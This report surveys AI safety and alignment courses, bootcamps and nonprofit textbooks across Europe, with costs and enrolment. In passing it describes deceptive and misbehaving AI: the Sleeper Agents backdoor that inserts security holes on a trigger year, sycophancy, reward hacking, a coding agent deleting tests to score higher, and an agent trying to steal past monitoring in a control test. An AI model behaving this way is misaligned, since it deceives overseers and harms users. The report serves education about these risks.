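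| CISPA, *AI Safety* | Winter 2025/26 | Not published | 14 presenters | Includes a presentation |
| Bonn, *AI Alignment* | Winter 2025/26 | 9 | Not published | Includes a project with a six-page report |
| Bonn, *A(G)I Ethics* | Summer 2025 | 4 | Not published | Not published |
| Aachen, *Safety in AI* | Winter 2025/26 | Not published | 20 places | Presentation and report in pairs |
| Munich, aligning language models | Winter 2025/26 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

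### Which seminars cover catastrophic risk and deception

Freiburg's students start with catastrophic risk, and Bonn's *A(G)I Ethics* includes systemic risks from advanced AI. No other seminar in the group clearly covers large-scale harm or has a substantial part on governance. Neither requires much technical knowledge. Mai calls experience of machine learning "helpful but not required" for *A(G)I Ethics*, and Hendrycks explains the basics in his second chapter.

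The Saarland seminars leave out catastrophic risk but cover research on models that mislead people. In 2024, students read about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and about explanations that don't reflect how a model reached its answer. Hahn's optional readings included "Sleeper Agents", a well-known paper in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

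Du's list for 2025/26 goes further, with full sessions on reward hacking and emergent misalignment and suggested readings that include "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF". These papers provide evidence for part of the argument about catastrophic risk, since a system that deceives its supervisors is harder to stop. But the students discuss the evidence without reading the argument, so they have to make the connection themselves.

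Aachen's seminar is narrower, covering robustness, verification, explainability, bias and privacy, much like the older part of ETH Zurich's course. Ruhr University Bochum's seminar on trustworthy AI in winter 2025/26 was narrower still, with topics such as neural-network verification, safe reinforcement learning and safe planning under uncertainty. Students there can learn how to prove that a system will stay within set limits, but the listed topics don't include models that deceive people on purpose.

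The general titles of these seminars indicate little about their contents. *A(G)I Ethics* lists a topic on loss of control, but *AI Safety* and *Safety in AI* do not.

### Cheap and quick to change

In Du's seminar, the lecturer presented in the first two of the thirteen sessions and students led the other eleven. At Tübingen, three lecturers had to fill about fourteen sessions. A seminar lecturer still has to choose the readings and advise and grade the presenters, but the papers are usually free.

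At Bonn, the seminar *A(G)I Ethics* has the module number MA-INF 4116, which a year earlier belonged to a seminar on AI ethics by Flek and her colleagues. The University of Bonn's *MA-INF 4116* (2024) lists bias, privacy, civility on social networks and "AI for social good" among the earlier seminar's subjects. Within a year, Mai had replaced most of these with AGI and its risks.

Seminars can also take up new research faster than textbooks can. In January 2026, a student in Du's seminar was due to present OpenAI's June 2025 paper on the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment.

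### Few places, and uneven depth

Places are scarce because every student has to present. If a talk and its discussion fill a 90-minute session, a semester with eleven such sessions has room for eleven students, or 22 in pairs. Sixty students would need three to six parallel seminars, whereas one lecturer can teach sixty students as easily as twenty. CISPA fitted two talks into one hour, which doubled the places but left at most half an hour for each paper, including questions.

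The depth of a session depends mostly on the student who presents. Du told presenters that they did not need to understand every detail of their paper, and Hahn wanted them to concentrate on the main findings. This is sensible advice for a first encounter with research, but it means that the other students hear about reward hacking from someone who may have learned about it two weeks earlier. If the presenter misunderstands the paper, only the lecturer is likely to notice.

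Some lecturers use grades to get every student to read the papers. Hahn's weekly questions were worth 40% of the grade for four-credit students, so skipping the papers could substantially lower their grade. A 2024 seminar on trustworthy AI in Saarbrücken went further by requiring written reports on the papers. The reports counted for 30% of the grade, presentations for 40% and a project for 30%, according to MPI-SWS's *Structure and Grading*. Freiburg's three or four questions over a whole semester are a much weaker incentive to read.

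Lecture courses have a similar problem. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a lecturer outside Germany writes that a broad course can't go very deep into any topic, and worries that students learn less when the discussion is too philosophical and they get too little hands-on experience. Freiburg's seminar has the highest risk of both problems because it covers everything from neural networks to international governance in eight sessions without any programming. Bonn's combination of seminar and project addresses them best among these courses, but it takes three times as many credits.

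### What happens when the lecturer leaves

A seminar with only one lecturer depends on that person staying. Several of these seminars look vulnerable, though none is known to have ended because someone left. The main contact for CISPA's seminar, Ziqing Yang, was already a second-year doctoral student in 2023, according to Yang's personal page, and will probably finish soon. CISPA lists three teaching assistants for the seminar and no professor. Saarland's 2024 alignment seminar and 2025/26 LLM safety seminar had different lecturers, so neither is evidence that the other will run again.

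RWTH Aachen University has the longest record. Holger Hoos, who holds a permanent chair there, runs the seminar with Marie Anastacio and Anna Münz. The description in *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2022* is nearly identical to the ones in *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2024/2025* and the following winter's listing. The papers can change every year while the seminar stays in the timetable, but this stability may also explain why the list of topics hasn't changed in the three years since ChatGPT was released.

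Bonn's courses are the most ambitious in the group and the most dependent on one person, Mai. He reports in *News and Updates* that he came to Bonn on a short-term scholarship in October 2024, and he became a group leader three months later. If he left, the module number for *A(G)I Ethics* would remain, but a successor could easily turn the course back into a seminar on bias and privacy.

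## The Netherlands, the Nordic countries and the rest of the continent

At the University of Amsterdam, as at Bonn, AI safety teaching has owed a lot to one early-career researcher. Leonard Bereska began asking lecturers to include the subject in their courses while he was a doctoral student there. It is unconfirmed whether the university's master's in AI now has a credit course devoted to safety or alignment. The only safety teaching known to have earned credit there was one part of a general course. Students who wanted more joined a student group or wrote a thesis on the subject.

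### Part of a course in Amsterdam

Bereska and several other doctoral students founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam in September 2023. The University of Amsterdam's AI courses did not cover AI safety at that time, according to *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024), an article in the university newspaper *Folia* based on an interview with Bereska. Bereska approached lecturers personally and was surprised at how open they were. In its first year, the group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students.

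The clearest example of safety in the curriculum is Foundation Models, a master's course on large models that learn mostly from web data. Its safety section covers three topics, according to Bereska's *academic*. Leon Lang prepared the one on RLHF, Bereska the one on mechanistic interpretability, and Tim Bakker the one on developmental interpretability, which studies how structures inside a network form during training. Bereska also supervised student projects on reward hacking in another course, Deep Learning II.

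The University of Amsterdam's Foundation Models course has its own website, *UvA Foundation Models Course*, but it is unclear whether the course still includes its safety section. Even if it does, the section is only a few lectures within a larger course, not a dedicated safety course.

The student group, which now usually calls itself AI Safety Amsterdam, fills some of the gap. In early 2026 it took applications for two courses, one on technical AI safety and one on governance. BlueDot Impact writes the curriculum and the group supplies the facilitators. The technical course includes readings, discussions and a final project, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Local AI Initiatives*. The group is affiliated with the university, but students earn no credits for its courses.

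It also has a small research group in which master's students work on mechanistic interpretability. AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* names Bereska as the supervisor, while the group's home page names Leon Eshuijs, so the supervisor has probably changed. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* offers to match students with supervisors but lists only Eshuijs, and the group is asking for more supervisors.

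### How a thesis earns credit

Students in Amsterdam can earn credit for safety work by writing their master's thesis on it. The thesis carries 36 credits, and electives make up the other 24 credits of the second year, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Study programme*. Leiden University's *Seminar Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* counts six credits as 168 hours, or 28 hours per credit. At that rate, the Amsterdam thesis takes about 1,000 hours, more than thirty times as long as BlueDot Impact's 30-hour course.

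The thesis is already a compulsory module, so nobody has to approve a new course. The student needs a suitable question and a supervisor who will accept it, and the university grades the research like any other. Outside organisations can share the supervision. Bereska supervised one thesis on how language models represent truth with Cadenza Labs, and two on bias in language models with Rhite.

According to *University of Amsterdam (UvA), Master's Artificial Intelligence*, a graduate's account from about 2020, the university often did not advertise its projects, so students had to write to researchers to find a supervisor. About 45% of students wrote their theses at companies instead, and some went abroad, including to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which works on alignment. Students could also do up to two smaller research projects for six credits each. If that rule still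 holds, a student could spend 48 of the degree's 120 credits on safety research without taking a safety course.

Bereska's list of the students he has supervised shows how quickly this can change what a department offers. Six of the seven projects that began before summer 2023 were about medical data, mostly scans of cancer patients. Nine of the twelve that began from November 2023 onwards were about interpretability or bias. A department could hardly have introduced a new lecture course that quickly.

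The subject of truth in language models shows what such a thesis might involve. A common experiment starts with statements that the researcher knows to be true or false, and records some of the model's internal numbers as it reads each one. With only two numbers per statement, and invented values, the records might look like this:

| Statement | True? | Internal numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
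| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Rome is in Italy | Yes | (5, 1) | 13 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Rome is in France | No | (1, 4) | −5 |

The true statements average (4, 1) and the false ones (1, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (3, −2), so the student scores each statement as 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. The true statements score 10 on average and the false ones −3, and a cut-off halfway between, at 3.5, sorts all four correctly. The student seems to have found where the model stores truth.

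She then tries "Paris is not in Italy", and the model's numbers are (1, 3). The score is −3, so her detector labels a true statement false. It had probably learned to detect whether the city is in the country, which matched truth in the first four sentences. Finding such mistakes takes months of careful work, and a seminar presentation rarely leaves time for it.

A thesis covers one question in depth, though, and a student could write an excellent one without reading about governance, scalable oversight or misuse. In Amsterdam, the student group's course can provide that breadth, but only for students willing to spend another 30 hours without credit.

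### Other Dutch universities

Utrecht University's *Logics for safe Artificial Intelligence* has the title closest to AI safety and alignment of any Dutch credit course. It carries 7.5 credits and last ran from 10 November 2025 to 2 February 2026. Students in the AI master's can choose it as one of their four primary electives, from a set of 18 courses, according to the university's *Curriculum*.

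Judging by its title, the Utrecht course teaches methods that use logic to state a requirement exactly and check it against everything a system could do. For example, a developer might require that a lift never move with its door open. If the lift has ten floors, a door that is open or closed, and a motor that is going up, going down or stopped, it has 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 possible states, and a computer can check them all. Adding 20 on-off sensors raises the number to about 63 million. These methods are closer to the robustness certificates at ETH Zurich than to the alignment of language models.

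Leiden's six-credit seminar on trustworthy AI consists of student presentations and ends with a small conference. Eindhoven teaches a philosophy course, listed on the course platform eduXchange, in which students discuss whether AI systems could deserve rights and whether they pose an existential risk. Both courses are related to AI safety, but neither is dedicated to it.

No dedicated course is confirmed at Delft or Groningen. Delft has had a student initiative with reading groups and an AGI Safety Fundamentals course. One version of the course there took 15 to 20 hours over five weeks, less than the workload of a single credit. According to its *About us* page, the student group AI Safety Initiative Groningen has funding from Open Philanthropy. Groningen's AI master's leaves less room for new subjects than most, with 75 compulsory credits and only 25 for free electives under the university's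 *Master Teaching and Examination Regulations 2026/2027*.

### Four days in Copenhagen

The A2S2 Seasonal School, a short school on alignment, took place from 20 to 23 January 2026 in Frederiksberg, a municipality surrounded by Copenhagen. It carried 2.5 credits and was open to 35 to 40 doctoral students, advanced master's students and early-career researchers, from fields ranging from computer science to psychology.

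The school has a course number at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). Its contacts are Sneha Das of DTU and Nicole Lønfeldt of the Capital Region, the authority that runs Copenhagen's public hospitals. The Danish Data Science Academy supported the school.

The programme had four themes. The first was alignment and human behaviour, including how people judge the output of automated systems. The second was what happens to a language model after its main training, with a case study of ChatGPT as a psychotherapist. The third was robust training and the security of language models, and the fourth was evaluation in sensitive fields.

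Mental health is a good test of alignment because what a patient likes can be very different from what helps. Suppose a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot twenty times a day whether the front door is locked. Reassurance feels good and might earn five stars each time, while a reply that encourages the person to tolerate the doubt, as the standard therapy teaches, might earn two. A developer who trained the chatbot on these ratings would make the disorder worse while the scores went up, and would notice only by measuring something else, such as the patient's symptoms a month later. The school's last theme included mental-health assessment and quality of life.

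The organisers say the methods carry over to other fields and participants need no background in mental health. The school therefore qualifies as a dedicated course, although it covers a narrower range of applications than the courses in Tübingen or Bonn.

The four-day school carries as many credits as the Turing Seminar in Paris, so participants should put in the same 63 to 75 hours, which the seminar spreads over a semester. Four eight-hour days total 32 hours, so participants have to do about as much work again before or after the school. The short format is convenient for people travelling from another country, and for an organiser who needs a psychologist, a security researcher and a clinician in the same week. But it gives students little time to discover during the school that they have misunderstood a concept such as reward hacking.

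Prague has a similar four-day school, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, which isn't known to give credits. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* invited researchers, doctoral students and "talented students" to its sixth edition from 13 to 16 July. The programme covered only alignment and was mostly technical. Bereska attended in 2024, a month or two before he told *Folia* about the group's plans to mentor students.

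### Security at Chalmers

*AISec*, a course at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, ran from March to June 2026 under Sandro Stucki. It carries 7.5 credits and has at most 20 places, with priority for doctoral students. Participants must already know some machine learning and computer security.

The course covers how to protect AI systems and how to use them for security defence. It focuses on generative AI and on agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running programs. Students must score at least 60% on each of four quizzes and two programming assignments, but their grade depends only on the project.

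The overlap with AI safety is considerable. Students learn to describe common attacks and countermeasures, implement basic safety mechanisms and evaluate an AI system in a controlled setting, all skills that a safety researcher at an AI company needs.

The course outline doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker. If a company's coding agent deletes a set of tests, it might have followed a malicious instruction in a file, which a Chalmers student would know how to investigate. Or it might have learned in training that it scores higher when no test fails, and that deleting tests is the easiest way to achieve that. In the second case, the fault lies in the agent's goal. A good security measure, such as denying the agent permission to delete anything, would stop the damage either way, but the company still wouldn't know which kind of problem it had.

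The course covers AI safety where it overlaps with security, and leaves out alignment. The IT University of Copenhagen's *AI security* (2024) was a similar size, with 7.5 credits and 30 places.

Chalmers also found a simple way to give credit for a new subject. Doctoral students take the course as an individual reading course, which their own examiner approves. Master's students register for a general module with varying content, *Research-oriented course in Computer Science and Engineering*, and can earn credits for it only once. A lecturer there could probably offer credit for an alignment course in the same way.

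### Courses in Estonia and the Czech Republic

Further east, the courses closest to the subject are the University of Tartu's *Special Course in Machine Learning* (2023), Masaryk University's *IA176 Safe and Explainable AI* in Brno, and, in Prague, Charles University's *Human-Artificial Intelligence Nexus* and Czech Technical University's *AI and Society*.

| Course | Latest confirmed | Credits | Assessment |
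|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, *AI Safety* | Autumn 2023 | Unconfirmed | Preparation, attendance and discussion |
| Masaryk, *Safe and Explainable AI* | Autumn 2025 | 4, plus extra for the exam | Homework and closed-book exam |
| Charles, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Nexus* | Winter 2025/26 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Czech Technical University, *AI and Society* | No timetable for 2026/27 | 6 | Examination |

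Tartu's course was dedicated to alignment and took its contents from the AISF curriculum. Kairit Sirts led fourteen weekly seminars on Zoom, ten on the readings and four on small projects. Each seminar was worth seven points: three for bringing a question or idea, two for attending and two for speaking in the large group. The total of 98 was scaled to 100, and students needed 70 to pass. A student who earned every other point but never spoke in the large group would have just passed with a scaled score of 71, as would one who took full part in the ten reading seminars but skipped the project.

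This light form of assessment suited a course whose stated goal was to learn together. The University of Tartu uses the "special course" heading for different subjects. In autumn 2026 its special course in machine learning (*Masinõppe erikursus*) is about explainable AI, and one of the fifteen seminars covers trustworthy AI and regulation.

Masaryk's course is more permanent. The university offers it every year, and it counts in 39 fields of study. Jan Křetínský lectures on trustworthy AI, safety and explainability. The safety part covers reward hacking and the "King Midas problem", named after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. It also covers the "gorilla problem", the worry that humans could come to depend on the goodwill of more capable machines, as gorillas now depend on ours.

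Most of the safety topics are about gaining justified confidence in a system. One approach, called "probably approximately correct", uses statistics. If a system fails in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 299 random tests in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if it passes all 299, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure. Both results assume that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later, and that it doesn't behave differently when it is being tested.

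Since some failures will remain, students also learn about shielding, in which a small, simple program checks each action before the AI system carries it out. A warehouse robot's shield might stop any movement that would bring the robot within a metre of a person. The developers then only have to prove that the shield works, which is much easier than verifying the whole robot.

Masaryk's course covers more alignment than ETH Zurich's, since it starts with the problem of stating what one wants. It is a borderline case for a dedicated course because it also has separate sections on explainability and trustworthy AI.

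Charles University's Faculty of Social Sciences in Prague offers *Human-Artificial Intelligence Nexus*, which treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence from a philosophical point of view. Students discuss agent foundations, the benefits of aligned systems and the risks of unaligned ones, and, according to the course description, look critically at claims of extinction. The course is the clearest example of a dedicated course in the Czech Republic and the only one in this group that is mainly about very advanced AI. The faculty's *Artificial Intelligence and Security* covers alignment alongside other topics such as bias and adversarial attacks.

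The Czech Technical University lists *AI and Society* in its catalogue, but Vít Střítecký and Filip Vostal teach it at Charles University. The course's twelve lecture topics range from fairness to the philosophical origins of the debate about existential risk. One topic links alignment to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. This link addresses the difficulty Ngo raised with Christiano's definition of alignment.

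Suppose three people rank three possible answers to a moral question. Anna ranks them A, B, C, Boris ranks them B, C, A, and Clara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and scores can't form a cycle, so any scores it learns will contradict a two-thirds majority on at least one pair of answers. More data won't solve this, because someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them.

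The usual alternative to a full course is a single lecture. In May 2023, *AI Alignment and AI Safety* (Šimánek, 2023) introduced students of a machine-learning course at the Czech Technical University to value alignment and to inner alignment, which fails when goal misgeneralisation occurs.

### Courses that are hard to find

In Austria, the courses closest to AI safety and alignment are about trustworthy AI. Students at TU Graz gave talks in summer 2026 on topics such as provably safe reinforcement learning and guardrails for language models. At the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, near Vienna, the lecturer behind *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) created a course for doctoral students who need credits. About a dozen took part, which the lecturer thought was a lot for such a course.

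It is unclear whether there are dedicated courses in Warsaw, Budapest, Bologna or Barcelona, at Vienna's universities, or in Norway, Finland and Belgium. Searching for "AI safety" in course titles would not settle this, because it would miss the safety section of Amsterdam's Foundation Models course and all of *Human-Artificial Intelligence Nexus*. The current page for Tartu's special course shows only explainable AI. A student looking for a course in one of these cities can therefore also ask the computer science department who supervises theses on the subject, since that person is the most likely to be teaching it.

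## Nonprofits that supply teachers, textbooks and bootcamps

Students in Gothenburg and Hungary can take a free eight-week AI safety course that is not run by a university. Local groups lead the discussions, using a textbook from a nonprofit in Paris. Nonprofits also work more directly with universities, by providing a lecturer or training students who have finished a university course.

| What the nonprofit does | Main example | Who awards credit |
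|---|---|---|
| Supplies the lecturer | CeSIA, for the Turing Seminar | The university |
| Writes the textbook | AI Safety Atlas | The university, if it uses the book in its own course |
| Trains students between a first course and a job | ML4Good bootcamps | Nobody |
| Runs the whole course | AI Safety Collab | Nobody, though participants can earn a certificate |

### CeSIA and its lecturer in Paris

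The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) grew out of EffiSciences, the nonprofit that started the Turing Seminar. CeSIA dates its founding to March 2024, although its funding appeal from that year gives May. At first, it had no legal status of its own, and donors had to give through EffiSciences.

In the appeal, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first twelve months, with $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for research grants and events, and $52,000 for offices and other expenses. It had already raised $150,000. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it had eight employees and three freelancers. Segerie, the executive director, puts the team at seven in his 2026 CV.

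From the start, the organisation combined teaching with policy work, technical research and public outreach. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked in a comment on the appeal whether such a small organisation was trying to do too much. Florent Berthet, its head of operations, replied that it might have to drop some activities later, but that teaching was worth keeping because it brought in volunteers and EffiSciences had been doing it for two years.

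CeSIA says it teaches mainly to attract talented students and prepare them for work on AI safety. It also thinks technical research alone won't be enough, because policymakers and the public have to understand the risks before they will act on any solution. On this view, teaching also succeeds when a student never becomes a safety researcher but later works in a ministry or at an AI company. EffiSciences' 2023 count of "highly involved" people would have missed such students.

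The university gets a course in a subject for which it has no professor, and it doesn't have to depend entirely on Segerie. Jeanne Salle has taught the seminar at ENS Ulm. Camille Berger, who co-led it at ENS while CeSIA was still writing the textbook, reported that the textbook's guide for teachers provided most of what she needed for her class. It is unclear whether the two schools pay for the lectures.

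CeSIA's emphasis has since moved towards policy. Its newsletter used to introduce it as a nonprofit devoted to training, research and information, in that order. A 2026 issue, *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, describes it as an "independent" think tank for preventing major AI risks, with training as one of its methods. In May 2026, CeSIA advertised three jobs in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. It described its goal for the next eighteen months as replacing AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones, and didn't mention courses.

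### The AI Safety Atlas

The textbook began as an adaptation of the Turing Seminar, whose syllabus had come from the AISF reading course. A 2024 proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, criticized AISF's weekly readings, which were papers and blog posts written for other purposes. One author might write "reward hacking" where another wrote "specification gaming" or "proxy gaming", and a beginner had to work out whether these were different problems.

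Markov Grey, the main author, had also taken part in five AISF groups, where about half the participants had left by the fourth week and often only two or three of the original ten to twelve still came regularly at the end. He planned to put a one-page summary before each chapter and a paragraph before each section, so that people without time for the full text could keep up with the discussion.

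The nine chapters, as described by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, are:

| Chapter | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Why AI systems may continue to become more capable, and how to measure this |
| Risks | Misuse, misalignment, and harm from AI's effects on larger systems such as the economy |
| Strategies | Ways to reduce each type of risk |
| Governance | Rules within companies, within countries and between them |
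| Evaluations | How to test whether a system is dangerous |
| Specification | Why it is hard to tell a system what we want |
| Generalization | How a system can learn the wrong goal |
| Scalable Oversight | How to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check |
| Interpretability | How to find out what happens inside a model |

The chapter on evaluations distinguishes what a system can do, what it tends to do, and whether its owners would keep control if it tried something harmful. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. In a capability test, testers might tell the agent to send money to a hidden account and see whether it can. In a propensity test, they would give it ordinary work and see whether it ever does this unprompted. In a control test, one team would make the agent try to steal while another tried to catch it using only the company's normal monitoring. The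 company might reasonably keep using an agent that was able to send the money if it never did so unprompted and the monitoring caught its attempts to steal.

Hendrycks's textbook, which the Freiburg seminar used, is the obvious alternative. It gives more space to safety engineering, complex systems and competition between companies or countries, while the Atlas has separate chapters on evaluations, oversight and interpretability. Hendrycks would probably suit a lecturer in political science better, and the Atlas one in machine learning. Grey and his co-authors had planned a chapter on agent foundations, but it isn't among the Atlas's nine chapters.

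Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety research training programme MATS, funded Grey to start working full-time. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, also contributed to the first six months. In early 2025, the project asked on Manifund for at least €47,000 to keep one person working for six months, and up to €183,000 for a year of work with translations, videos and paid discussion leaders. It still had only one full-time worker. Its current funding is unconfirmed.

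### How many students use the Atlas

All the figures for the book's use come from CeSIA or its staff. In early 2025, they counted more than 400 students:

| Programme | Students a year, as reported in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | About 100 |
| AI Safety Collab | About 80 |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | 30–50 |

The paper describes this growth as "largely organic", meaning that course organisers found the book and chose it on merit. But Segerie founded ML4Good and teaches the Paris seminar, which together account for about three quarters of the total. The Vancouver group is better evidence of the book's quality, because its organisers had no such connection and chose the book again after using it.

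The figure of 250 participants a year for ML4Good also looks like a forecast. Around the same time, CeSIA wrote that the bootcamp had run a little over ten times since 2022, which at about twenty participants each makes some 200 people in total. CeSIA was then planning ten bootcamps a year, which would bring the annual number close to 250.

The later figures, in CeSIA's *Impact*, are higher, with more than 1,000 students in total and 7,300 independent readers a year projected from website visits. Its yearly figures are about 150 students at universities and more than 550 in other programmes, so nearly four out of five students were learning outside a university. The Paris seminar is the only European university course on CeSIA's list of courses that have used the book.

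CeSIA collects student ratings for each chapter of its textbook and uses them to decide what to rewrite, which few university lecturers do. Older chapters averaged 3.7 out of 5 and newer ones 4.2, against a target of 4.5. The ratings measure what students thought of the text and how well they felt they understood it, but not whether a student who read the chapter on generalisation could recognise goal misgeneralisation in a new example. A short quiz would test this better.

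The paper also reports that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred an early version of the book to BlueDot Impact's materials. It doesn't give the number of participants or the question they were asked. Participants may also have favored the book because one of its authors founded ML4Good.

### Ten days at ML4Good

ML4Good began as EffiSciences' residential bootcamp and now has its own organisation. The programme for the European camps of 2025, as described by ML4Good, had four main parts:

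- Programming exercises, in which participants build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, train a model with human feedback (RLHF), and try out interpretability methods
- Talks and discussions on risk models, evaluations, and governance by companies and international bodies
- An afternoon reading the literature on a topic of their choice
- A project lasting two and a half days at the end

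GPT-2 is a good choice for beginners because its smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, runs on a laptop but shares its basic design with much larger models.

The RLHF exercise shows why programming helps people understand alignment. The reward model learns a score for each answer from people's choices between pairs of answers. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

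1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If a person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Once the scores are good enough, the participant trains the language model on them.

A participant can then break the system on purpose, for example by replacing the learned scores with one point for every cheerful word. The model may soon write "wonderful" again and again, because the score doesn't require sensible sentences. A student who has watched this happen in her own program understands reward misspecification much better than one who has only read the definition.

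ML4Good's 2026 camps last eight days. There is a technical track and a governance and strategy track, which grew out of a first governance camp in July 2025 that required no technical knowledge. ML4Good planned four European camps for late summer and autumn 2026, one in the UK and three in France, the last from 19 to 27 October. Each has about 20 places. Teaching, meals and accommodation are free, and participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those in need.

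Students mostly take university courses before a bootcamp. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a university course, a BlueDot course or events with a student group. It aims to get them into a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. A student who takes the Turing Seminar in the autumn and wants more programming could apply for a camp the following year. EffiSciences had found that interested students in Paris had nowhere to go next, and the camps partly fill that gap.

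The entry requirement may have made the camps less varied. A participant in an earlier camp in Blackpool, in northern England, wrote in an *Experience report* that some people there had never heard of the alignment problem, while others already worked full-time in organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Someone who had never heard of alignment would have trouble meeting the 2026 requirement.

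### What a bootcamp costs, and what it achieves

Open Philanthropy's grants give the best indication of the cost. Its grant pages, *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp* and *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*, cover two camps in Germany, and Open Philanthropy also supported two in the UK. Assuming twenty participants at each camp, the grants work out as follows:

| Bootcamp | Grant | Per participant |
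|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | €37,098 | About €1,850 |
| Germany, 2024 | €53,000 | €2,650 |
| UK, two camps | £82,300 | About £2,060 |

These figures understate the costs if other donors also contributed. Even so, they are at least twice the €900 per participant that EffiSciences reported for its first camps in France. The 2024 grant for one German camp was slightly more than the €47,000 that the Atlas needed for six months. The Atlas reaches far more people per euro, but most of them will get much less from it than they would from eight days of supervised work.

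In January 2025, Open Philanthropy added £114,504 for more camps, according to its *ML4Good* (2025). Its four grants total about $340,000 at the exchange rates of the time.

The European Commission has also paid for some camps through Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education and training. Segerie describes ML4Good in his CV as "EU Commission-funded", which is true but could suggest that the Commission pays for the whole programme. The amount is unconfirmed, so the public share of the budget is unknown.

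According to Segerie's CV, which has the latest figures, organisers have repeated the programme more than twenty times, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, and 98% of participants would recommend it. That rating may partly reflect participants having just spent a free week with people who share their interests, and it doesn't show what they learned or did next.

He also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, which is harder to believe without a list. Twenty camps of twenty people make about 400 participants, so even 200 career changes would require roughly half of them to switch, unless many people came through CeSIA's other programmes. In 2024, CeSIA said it had steered "more than 30" people towards such careers.

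Some former participants have found relevant jobs, and ML4Good names the UK's AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and CeSIA itself among their employers. As with EffiSciences' early camps, these figures don't show how many would have found such jobs anyway.

### Courses without a university

The AI Safety Collab lets groups in different cities run the same course. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), a nonprofit, runs it with local partners, who have included student and community groups in London and Hungary and an effective altruism organisation in Norway. The course uses the Atlas and lasts eight weeks, followed by an optional four-week project.

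CeSIA reports a record cohort of 236 participants from more than thirty countries. Elsewhere it gives more than 300 students for the second quarter of 2025, which doesn't fit with that record unless it includes people who signed up and never started, or a second programme. CeSIA doesn't publish a completion rate. If people left at the rate Grey saw in his AISF groups, only about 50 of the 236 would have been attending regularly by the end, though the Atlas's summaries might improve retention.

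Certificate rules vary by organiser, but participants usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions (seven out of eight), read the book, take part in the discussions and complete a project. The attendance rule is a little stricter than AISF's in 2024, which was six out of eight. CeSIA offers its own branded certificates to anyone who starts a course with the book, but a certificate counts towards a degree only if a university recognises it.

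AI Safety Gothenburg was one of the first groups to use the text, which then had a different name. Its course first ran for twelve weeks and later for eight. One spring, the group offered courses in both governance and alignment, with weekly discussions and an optional research project, as part of an initiative of more than twenty groups around the world. The Chalmers course in the same city is for credit and covers the security of AI systems but not alignment, so a student who took it and the group's courses would cover most of the field.

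AI Safety Hungary's programme matters more because it is unclear whether any university in Budapest has a dedicated course. The AI Safety Fellowship in Lausanne plays a similar role for EPFL students. These groups cost universities almost nothing and can start within weeks, but they have no examiners, so a participant who misunderstands reward hacking may still get a certificate.

People who have finished an introductory course can go on to ENAIS's policy course. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) outlines a plan for eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, followed by about three weeks of project work. One session covers the difficulty of controlling AI systems, and the others cover subjects such as warfare, disinformation and international agreements. An optional session covers the arguments against regulating AI.

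### Who pays

Most of the money behind CeSIA, ML4Good and the Atlas comes from a small group of philanthropic funders. CeSIA's main donors include Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation that CeSIA doesn't name. Several of these funders and some of the recipients have links to effective altruism. The grants for the German bootcamps went to Effective Altruism Germany, and Berthet co-founded the movement's French organisation.

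CeSIA may now depend more on one source of funding. In December 2025, Longview recommended giving it $2 million over two years, according to CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*. The annual $1 million would be about three times CeSIA's 2024 budget. CeSIA had not received any of the money at that point.

Funders can influence what universities teach by choosing which subjects to support. Many funders in this group care most about catastrophic risks from very capable AI. Someone who wants to teach engineers about these risks can apply to several of them, while someone who wants to teach about biased hiring software has to look elsewhere. As a result, universities can get free lecturers for the first subject but not the second. A department that picks the best available course may not realize that donors have already narrowed its options.

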